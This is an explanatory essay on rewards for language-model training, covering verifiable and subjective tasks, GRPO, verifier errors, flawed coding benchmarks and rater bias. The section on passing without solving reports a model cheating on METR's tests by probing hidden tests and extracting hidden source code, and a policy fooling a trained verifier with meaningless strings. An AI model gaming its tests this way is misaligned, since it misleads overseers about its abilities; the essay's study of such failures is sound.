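# Rewards for checkable and subjective tasks, and learning reward from preference comparisons

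## What is a reward, and what makes a task checkable or subjective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, receives a number called the reward that grades the attempt, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. For decades researchers used the method mainly for games and control problems, such as backgammon or balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the reward came with the problem. The rules of backgammon determine who has won, and a simulator detects when the pole falls. A language model's answer doesn't come with a score, so somebody has to decide what makes one answer better than another and turn that decision into numbers.

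Developers assign rewards in two main ways. In the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, set out in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people judged samples of a model's output, and a second model learned to predict their judgements. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) shifted the emphasis to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. These newer models still get a good deal of training on human judgements.

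### How training uses the number

Lambert illustrates the basic loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. It earns reward when its switching brings the room closer to the target, and over many rounds it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. A rule like this, which maps situations to actions, is called a policy. When the learner is a language model, the policy is the model itself. The situation is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and the reward is usually a single number for all of it.

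A reward is a single number, so it gives a model little guidance. The teaching notes in Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compare it to a grade in a class, which rises with the quality of the work but does not tell the student how to answer any particular question. The model therefore has to try several answers and learn from the differences between their rewards. For problems with correct answers, Lambert describes a cycle in which the model generates multiple answers to multiple questions, a small adjustment to its parameters makes the correct ones more probable, and the process repeats on the same questions. This kind of training can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a model that imitates written examples goes through them once or twice.

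Training therefore needs rewards for a very large number of answers. The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert helped develop, uses roughly 10,000 prompts. If the model wrote eight answers to each prompt on each of a hundred passes (both figures are only for illustration), eight million answers would need rewards. A person who spent five minutes on each answer, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to score them all. Nobody could score the answers in advance either, because the policy changes as it learns and keeps producing new ones.

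The numbers also have to be higher for better answers than for worse ones. A marker who gives every answer to a question one point too many does little harm, since the better answers still score higher. If the marker gives them all the same number, the training has no basis for favoring one over another. A marker who scores a worse answer highest does damage, because the training then makes that answer more frequent, and nothing else in the process measures quality and could reveal the mistake. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

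### Is there a right answer, and what does it cost to find?

How hard it is to get such a number depends on the task. Consider three prompts:

- What is 4,817 × 392?
- Write a eulogy for my grandmother, who taught the piano and disliked fuss.
- Write a thirty-page argument, from the published research, on whether a certain diet protects against heart disease.

The multiplication has one right answer, 1,888,264, which a calculator can confirm. The eulogy has no such answer, because one daughter may want the story about the runaway dog and another may find it out of place at a funeral, and neither is mistaken. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences* makes the same point with the question of which of two poems is better. No program can mark the eulogy or the diet argument, but the diet argument's conclusion is true or false regardless of how readers feel about it.

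A common habit is to call the first prompt objective and put the other two together as subjective, or to sort tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable. That runs two questions together. One is whether any fact settles which output is better. The other is what it costs to establish that fact. For the multiplication the fact exists and costs almost nothing. For the diet argument it exists and may cost a specialist several weeks, and the weeks may not be enough. For the eulogy no amount of money buys the answer, because beyond the tastes of the people in the room there is nothing to find out. (Their tastes are facts too, and often cheap ones: ask the daughters.)

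There are three kinds of task. A verifiable task is one whose outputs a program or fixed procedure can grade with little effort and few errors. A hard-to-check task has a right answer that is difficult or laborious to establish. In a subjective task, the quality of an output depends on the judge's taste or values, so competent judges can disagree without any of them being wrong.

In practice, the two-way split puts very different tasks in the same category. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes both commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation as non-verifiable because no mechanical check exists for either. But whether a wine glass survives a fall onto stone has a right answer that almost anyone can give immediately, while a question about duties to a dying parent may not. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares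 dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. People can also judge some tasks easily without a precise rule. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of judging whether an image contains a bus, when hardly anyone can define exactly what makes an image contain one.

Whether a fact exists is the question that Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts into mathematics. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. H(Y) measures how uncertain Y is before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ratio

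R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

is the task's reliability ceiling, the fraction of the uncertainty that the prompt can resolve. Whatever falls short of 1 has two parts:

1 − R* = δr + δu

δr stands for information that exists but is missing from the prompt, and δu stands for matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value. Both are zero in arithmetic. In medical diagnosis, δr is positive, and more tests reduce it. In creative writing, δu is positive, and more information doesn't remove it. In the eulogy example, the remark that the grandmother disliked fuss reduces δr, while the daughters' disagreement about the dog contributes to δu.

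Majumdar looks for signs of this in benchmark scores. On mathematics benchmarks where the best models now score about the same, their scores are close to perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the best models also have similar scores, but well below the maximum. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because writing scores depend on the marker, and inconsistent marking could also keep them down. The scheme is also incomplete for our purposes because it counts information but not the labour of checking. An argument whose premises are all in the prompt could have no gap in Majumdar's sense and still take a referee months to check.

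### What makes checking expensive

Rewards can require millions of checks, so the absolute amount of work each check takes matters more than how it compares with the work of solving the task. The blog post *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) uses the relative measure, and gives translation as a hard case, since to be sure of a translated paragraph one has to translate it. By that measure, long sums also look like poor candidates, because checking one takes about as much work as doing it, as the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes of adding two 900-digit numbers. But they are about the best candidates there are, because a computer does the work in a tiny fraction of a second.

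The same essay lists what makes a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the result comes in degrees, so solutions can be ranked. The multiplication meets all of these conditions except the last. The diet argument fails first on speed. The essay's example, a diet of bison and broccoli, takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. The essay calls the condition about agreement "objective truth", which is somewhat questionable, because judges can agree and be wrong, or disagree about a question that has an answer. As an example of mistaken agreement, Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the ether, a supposed medium for light that does not exist.

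Even much shorter checks can take too much work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) considers a model that answers yes or no for each of a set of laws. To check the answers, an expert would have to read the documents carefully, which is an unreasonable amount of work for what may be a single training label. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that in this situation the ground truth exists but is usually inaccessible, so developers have to build substitutes for it.

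The effort of checking is the easier problem to solve, since a developer can sometimes do the work once, in advance. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. But preparing these checks also takes work. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project to train models that operate ordinary software through the screen, needs a separate check for every exercise, and each check must return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a reference version of the finished job. Writing these checks by hand took so much work that the team automated it. Some other tasks become checkable with time. A forecast that nobody can check today can be checked in a year, although the training run will be long over by then.

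Spending more on human judgement helps less when the errors all lean in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise tasks as those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They cite compelling but false mathematical proofs among the mistakes of current models. Ten referees who each overlook a different step of the diet argument will together catch most of the mistakes, but if they all trust the same flawed kind of study, ten opinions are no better than one. A policy rewarded for convincing them will then learn to cite such studies.

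### Verifiers and reward models

A verifier is a program or fixed procedure that decides whether an output meets a stated condition. For the multiplication problem, it finds the final number in the response and compares it with 1,888,264. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model reached its answer. A verifier can also check tasks with many correct answers, such as writing a program to sort a list, by running the model's code on sample lists and inspecting the results. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Verifiers make mistakes, but their accuracy doesn't decline with fatigue, and each check takes little compute.

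When nobody can write a verifier for a task, a reward model takes its place. It is usually a language model altered to take a prompt and a response and return a single score instead of text. People choose the better response from each of many pairs, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with their choices, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. Lambert reports that the 2022 InstructGPT recipe trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used it to supply the reward for training on 31,000 prompts. The score only predicts what the judges would have preferred, and Lambert calls it a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developer cares about.

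*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, identifies a different main difficulty with each of these two sources. With a verifier, success may be rare, and the policy has to happen upon a correct answer before there is anything to reinforce. With human feedback, the judgements are noisy and vary from person to person. The survey concludes that the two methods complement each other and that human feedback is still necessary for subjective tasks. A verifier therefore suits the multiplication, and human feedback more or less suits the eulogy. Neither suits the diet argument, because no program can mark it and a reward model fitted to readers' verdicts learns what readers find convincing, even if the argument is unsound.

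### Tasks that mix the kinds

Most real requests mix checkable and subjective parts. When a patient asks what her new blood thinner does, the answer needs the right dose and the right warnings about other drugs, which can be checked in a pharmacist's reference book. It also needs wording that won't frighten her, and how much detail is kind depends on the patient. The eulogy has checkable facts too, such as the grandmother's name and the number of her children. *Tournament Style RL* reasonably counts supportive advice, along with stories and jokes, among the things that have no single correct answer, but parts of that advice can still be checked. For example, advice to a tenant facing eviction can be warm and still misstate the law.

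Lambert contrasts a sum of prime numbers, which a verifier can mark, with an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. He describes the explanation's clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness as qualities without a definitive correct answer. Accuracy can be checked, however, because opportunity cost has a textbook definition, and a response that confuses it with the purchase price is wrong. The explanation therefore mixes checkable and subjective qualities, and nobody has separated them. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) define the quantity that training should increase as a composite of correctness, readability, style and other qualities, and add that this composite may not always be measurable.

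When developers separate the parts, they have to decide how much each counts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a computer environment will display after an action. A second language model scores each prediction from 5 to 25 for quality, and a verifier, where one exists, gives it 0 or 25. The project combines the two scores at nine to one in favour of quality. Suppose someone applied that ratio as a weighted average to the patient's question. A gentle answer with the wrong dose could get 25 for quality and 0 from the verifier, for a total of 22.5. A brusque answer with the right dose could get 15 and 25, for a total of 16. Training would then favour the dangerous answer, unless the quality score also reflected the error.

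After a model learned to exploit a reward with several components, Verma gated the reward on correctness, so that the other qualities earn nothing until the answer is right. This is clearly the better design for the blood thinner example, and it works because the dose is easy to look up. A long, well-written scientific argument can't be gated this way, because nobody can check in time whether it is correct.

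## How is a verifiable answer rewarded, and how far can the check be trusted?

A verifier has to find the final answer in a response before comparing it with the answer key. Developers therefore ask the model to put its final result in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting, and a short search pattern extracts the contents. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model adds up the prime numbers below 20 and boxes 77, which matches the key and earns a reward of 1. Because the verifier checks only the boxed result, a response with two mistakes that cancel out would also earn 1.

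For code, the verifier runs the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs the developer already knows. In Lambert's example, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. Developers commonly give a reward of 1 only if every test passes, though some give partial credit for the share that pass. A function that only looked up those three values in a table would also pass.

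A program can check an instruction too, if the instruction asks for something countable. Suppose someone wants a eulogy of at most 200 words that mentions the piano twice. A few lines of code can count the words and the pianos, although they can't tell whether the eulogy is any good. The team behind *Tülu 3* (2024) trained on 14,973 prompts with constraints of this sort and wrote a checking function for each type of constraint. It used equally many mathematics problems: 7,473 school word problems from a collection called GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from one called MATH. (The total of 29,946 is about three times the round figure of 10,000 sometimes given for this stage.)

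### One update, worked through

Training then has to turn these ones and zeros into changes to the model. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. Say the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

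advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

The advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, for a correct answer and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, for a wrong one. For each answer, the program computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely, then multiplies the change by the answer's advantage. Adding the sum of these results to the parameters makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

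*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that all the words in an answer share its advantage. A muddled step in a correct answer is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps around it. Over many samples this should mostly average out, because answers that contain the muddled step will be wrong more often.

The advantages depend on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set every advantage to zero in this case because the problem is too easy or too hard for the current model to learn from.

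The size of the reward doesn't affect this calculation. The Tülu 3 team gave 10 for a correct answer instead of 1, and GRPO would have turned each 10 into the same +1.73. The team used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need that network because it takes its baseline from the group of answers, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes.

Developers usually add a penalty for changing the model too much:

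objective = average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement. When the Tülu 3 team lowered β, the model moved further and its average score across many benchmarks usually fell. The team called this overoptimisation, which means training so hard on an imperfect reward that real quality declines. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, writes in his textbook that models are robust to overoptimisation in mathematics and code, which is more optimistic than these experiments support.

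### The name came after the method

Little of this was new in 2024. Lambert says that rewarding a system for correct answers is almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. In 2022 and 2023, STaR and TRICE used known answers to train language models to reason, and the later VinePPO gave rewards of 1 or 0 on GSM8K and MATH. The Tülu 3 team introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Its first choice had been "ground truth rewards", but that name didn't suit tasks such as writing a program to sort a list, where an answer can be right without matching any single true answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also traces the idea to DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO.

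The gains in Tülu 3 were modest. The smaller of its two main models improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the larger one stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verified reward, but the results were noisier, so they used the verifier alone. The first large successes were OpenAI's o1, previewed two months before the method was named, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Both used far more of this training, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

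### Does easy checking make a task easy to learn?

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general rule from this success in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense if people agree on what a good answer is and the check is fast, works at scale, is accurate and gives a graded result. Training can then make many updates, each carrying a lot of information. Wei allows that most checks fail the last condition because they return only right or wrong, but averaging over many examples gives a graded number. In the update above, two correct answers out of eight give 0.25, which grades the model on the problem rather than any single answer.

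Wei's main evidence is that almost every popular benchmark of the past ten years meets the first four conditions, and that AI systems have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who design benchmarks choose tasks they can mark, and we have no similar collection of hard-to-mark tasks to show AI failing. No one measures verifiability on a scale either, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. His better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions and tests them. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. A candidate either holds them or doesn't, and a smaller one is better, so this problem meets all five conditions.

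Anyone can check a finished sudoku from the rules, but many tasks are easy to check only because somebody wrote an answer key or a set of tests beforehand. These don't always cover every answer. For the prompt "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles many answers, but a name that isn't on the list still has to be looked up. The key or tests must also be right, since a verifier with a wrong key rewards wrong answers.

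Critics of this line of thought object that checking isn't always easier than doing. Wei agrees, noting that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. But a layperson can see whether a website's photos load and not whether it leaks passwords, so Wei oversimplifies when he says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works.

 

It is easy to write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A checker can avoid passing programs that never stop by rejecting every program it can't analyse, but then it also rejects some that do stop. This matters for training because a verifier has to judge whatever the policy produces, and training favours outputs that pass for any reason. A check that works well on ordinary answers may therefore work badly on the answers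 that training selects.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). In mathematics, false rejections are much more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) omits them from its optimistic account, which states that a deterministic verifier removes the errors of a reward model and that the only remaining error is false acceptance.

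The two errors affect training differently. In the example with eight answers, if the verifier rejects one of the two correct answers because it gives a decimal where the answer key has a fraction, the other correct answer gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. The policy then partly learns to write fractions, which does little harm. If the verifier rejects both correct answers, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. False rejections therefore mostly waste training, although they can also steer the policy away from good answers that look unusual.

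Suppose the verifier accepts the two correct answers and one wrong one. All three get +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. If the wrong answer passed because of a trick that works on any problem, more answers will use the trick next time, and those will pass too. Eventually all eight may use it. The average reward is then 1, the maximum, and the standard deviation is zero, so the rewards provide no signal for changing the model, even though every answer is wrong.

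Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based verifiers make these errors. They collected 8,000 model responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each matched the stored answer, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its judgements agreed closely with those of two people. When any of the three verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They failed to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90°. They rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

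A similar test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found 52 false rejections and no false acceptances among 500 answers. One problem was to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The answer key had 448/15625 and the model wrote 0.028672, which is the same number, but the verifier marked it wrong.

These errors also tend to cluster on the same problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on eight answers to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. A verifier that rejects one correct answer is thus likely to reject the others, and the problem drops out of training. The review also describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. The audit also found that the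 verifier's rules accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more. For 4,817 × 392, which is 1,888,264, the verifier would have accepted 1,888,263.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong, and improving how the verifier compares answers would not fix that. The review cites a sample of exercises in turning questions into database queries, 62% of which had errors in their annotations.

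### When the check is a set of tests

Software tests produce both kinds of error, and OpenAI documented them in two widely used coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems drawn from real repairs to open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the bug and the code before the repair, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024, with three experts reviewing each one, to get rid of unfair tests.

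OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't specify. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three, and models often failed after fixing only the described bug. A developer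 who trained on such problems would reward the model for guessing names and unstated requirements.

Models can also pass these tests because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research institute Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

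OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. Besides the faults it had found in the older benchmark, OpenAI found tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers named these weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

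The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score would have to come from broken tasks, where a pass may mean an incomplete fix or a lucky guess.

### Passing without solving

A capable model can also look for unintended ways to pass. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, observed this in June when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

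METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

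The model's estimated ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. If they count as failures, which is METR's usual practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR excludes them, the time horizon is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

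This was an evaluation, so people could examine suspicious successes and decide how to count them. They have far less opportunity to do that in a training run with millions of answers. An exploit that no one detected would get a reward of 1, and the next update would make it more likely.

### Verifiers that can read

The claim that rules can check only about 60% of mathematics problems comes from a 2025 paper by Su and colleagues. They report that 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data have a single number as the answer, which a rule can check, and that the share falls to 45.4% for questions from many subjects. The mathematics data are 773,000 questions from Chinese educational websites. Their stored answers average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, because many include explanations or cover several sub-questions, while answers in GSM8K and MATH average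 about one word. The 60% figure therefore depends on how these answers were written as much as on the mathematics, and a developer could raise it by rewriting the answer key.

For answers that rules can't check, Su and colleagues use a language model as the verifier. The model is given the question, the last step of the response and a reference answer written by an expert, and it judges whether the two answers match. This is much easier than judging an answer without a reference. The reward can be the verdict, 1 or 0, or the probability the verifier assigns to a match, so a doubtful match might earn 0.6. The approach works for exam questions in law, medicine or economics whose answers take a sentence to state. It still requires someone who knows the answer, so it can't be used to score the diet argument.

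On college-level questions from 48 subjects, a small model trained with rule-based rewards got 24.2% right. When the model-based verifier supplied the rewards, it got 27.3% with yes-or-no rewards and 31.2% with probabilities. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with rule-based rewards fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with the model-based verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

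These comparisons probably overstate the new method's advantage. The rule only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response, and a long reference rarely appears word for word. The final results were also marked by a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose judgements had been used to train the small verifier, so a policy trained to satisfy the verifier could have picked up habits that Qwen2.5-72B tends to mark highly. However, Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with GPT-4o, and the later conference version, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), reports high agreement between strong language models and human evaluators.

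Another design checks answers with rules and uses a model to recheck only those the rules reject. *TinyV* (2025) does this with a small model and reports pass rates up to 10% higher on a set of problems whose answers are hard to match. Huang and colleagues tested a similar combination and reached an average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

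To improve the second opinion, they then trained a verifier specifically for the job. It was more accurate than the original model on a fixed set of answers, but did worse in reinforcement learning. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent grades for the same answers did not improve and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce certain meaningless strings of text that the verifier accepted. On a second dataset, performance dropped from 58.7% to 55.5% when they used the trained verifier.

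A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work in training. Huang and colleagues had better results with a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout the run, perhaps because a strange answer had no reasoning to disrupt. Another of their verifiers also remained reliable during training, even though it failed when the researchers tested it on the meaningless strings. They suspect that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness.

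## Why are absolute scores for subjective work unreliable?

No verifier can grade eulogies, so a developer who wants to train a model to write them needs human judgements. The most direct method is to ask people to score each eulogy on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, and use the scores as rewards. But a score depends on both the eulogy and the person scoring it. If one eulogy gets a 7 and another gets a 5 from someone else, the first may be better, or its rater may be more generous.

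### What goes into a rating

An equation separates these influences. When rater j scores output i at time t,

rating = a_j × q_i + b_j + d_j(t) + e

Here q_i is the quality of the output, which nobody can observe directly. We assume for now that all raters have the same taste, so each output has only one q_i.

The offset, b_j, is the number of points the rater adds to or subtracts from every score. In educational testing, this is called severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay markers, defines severity as a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. The offset therefore depends on which reference is chosen, and the audit uses the pooled scores of human markers.

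The stretch, a_j, is the number of points the rater gives for one unit of quality. A rater who gives almost everything a 6, 7 or 8 has a smaller stretch than one who uses the whole scale. The drift, d_j(t), is the change in the rater's standards while rating, for example because they get tired or have just read several bad eulogies.

The random error, e, is the part of a score that would change if the same person scored the same eulogy again under the same conditions. It can be large. As a rule of thumb, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats a person's repeated ratings on a 100-point scale as consistent if they differ by up to 15 points, and as clearly inconsistent only if they differ by more than 30. A rater could give a eulogy 60 on Monday and 75 on Thursday and still count as consistent.

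### Two raters and two stories

Suppose rater 1 gives story A an 8 and story B a 7, while rater 2 gives A a 5 and B a 3. Both prefer A. If rater 1's scores are the true qualities, rater 2's scores follow the rule 2q − 11, where q is the true quality. But the four scores fit equally well if rater 2's are the true qualities and rater 1's follow the rule 0.5q + 5.5.

Now suppose that each story has only one reader. Rater 1 reads B and gives it a 7, and rater 2 reads A and gives it a 5. A reward model fitted by regression chooses its scores r(A) and r(B) to make the squared error as small as possible:

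error = (r(A) − 5)² + (r(B) − 7)²

The model has zero error when r(A) = 5 and r(B) = 7, but these scores rank the stories in the wrong order. If a policy wrote both stories for the same prompt, their mean reward would be 6 and the standard deviation 1, so GRPO would give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. Training would then favour B, the story that both raters like less.

If raters are assigned to stories at random, the opposite assignment is equally likely, and it gives A an 8 and B a 3. With many ratings of each story, the reward model would learn the averages, 6.5 for A and 5 for B, which are in the right order. A reward model also pools information from similar stories, so random assignment does limited harm in a large dataset.

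Differences between raters do lasting harm when raters aren't assigned at random. Suppose the generous rater scores the funny eulogies and the harsh one scores the solemn ones. With scores like those above, the funny eulogies average 7.5 and the solemn ones 4, so the regression estimate for the effect of humour is 3.5 points. More data collected the same way would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The error would be easy to find if the training data recorded who gave each score and the raters had scored some of the same eulogies, but Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS* that the standard way of fitting a reward model drops the rater's identity.

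When one person scores both stories, the offset cancels:

(a × q_A + b) − (a × q_B + b) = a × (q_A − q_B)

The stretch still affects the size of the difference but not its sign. This is the main theoretical argument for asking people to compare outputs, but it doesn't prove that people make smaller errors when they compare. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds no provable advantage for comparisons if bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both kinds of judgement.

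Ji and colleagues also object to models in which a rating is the true reward plus a fixed bias and some noise. If the bias differs between outputs, a worse output can get a higher average rating than a better one, and collecting more ratings won't correct the error. They think it is more realistic to assume that a rater's average scores rank outputs correctly but distort the differences between them. In their example, an output with a true reward of r between 0 and 1 gets an average score of r². The difference between true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.03, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 grows to 0.17.

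Such distortions matter because training increases the average reward. A plain style of eulogy might always have a true reward of 0.6, while a daring style has 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The daring style averages 0.55, so the plain style is better on average. But if the rater's scores are the squares of the true rewards, the plain style averages 0.36 and the daring style 0.425. Training on these scores would lead the policy to the worse style, even though the rater put every eulogy in the right order.

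### How many levels can people tell apart?

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews psychology experiments on this kind of scoring, called absolute judgement, in which a person meets one stimulus at a time and identifies it from a known set. In one experiment, Irwin Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz. Listeners answered each tone with a number, and he then told them the right one. They never made mistakes with two or three different tones and rarely did with four, but they often did with five or more.

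Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each additional bit doubles the number of alternatives. Listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits no matter how many tones Pollack used, which is enough to tell about six tones apart. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. The average across all the one-dimensional stimuli Miller reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

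Pollack could change the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 with almost no effect on how well listeners identified the tones. A listener who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, could not identify all ten when Pollack mixed them.

A finer answer scale didn't help either. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose from only as many answers as there were positions. In both cases, the answers conveyed about 3.25 bits of information about the position, so a developer who replaces a 10-point scale with a 100-point one shouldn't expect much more information. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point scales on the intuition that finer categories add little, and that Pollack's results supported this intuition.

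Miller said that the limit applies only to stimuli that vary in one way. People recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words, which differ in many ways at once. Even with a dot in a square, which varies in only two ways, people could identify about 24 positions (4.6 bits). Eulogies differ in far more ways than tones, so readers can easily tell hundreds of them apart. But to give an overall score, readers have to place each eulogy on a single line from bad to good. A similar limit seems plausible there, but none of these experiments tested judgements of quality.

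### Is a score a hidden comparison?

Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that the limit arises because people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. A listener judges how the current tone differs from the previous one and adds the difference to the previous tone's label. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6. In their account, errors come mainly from turning the perceived difference into a label, which would explain why spreading the tones further apart barely helps.

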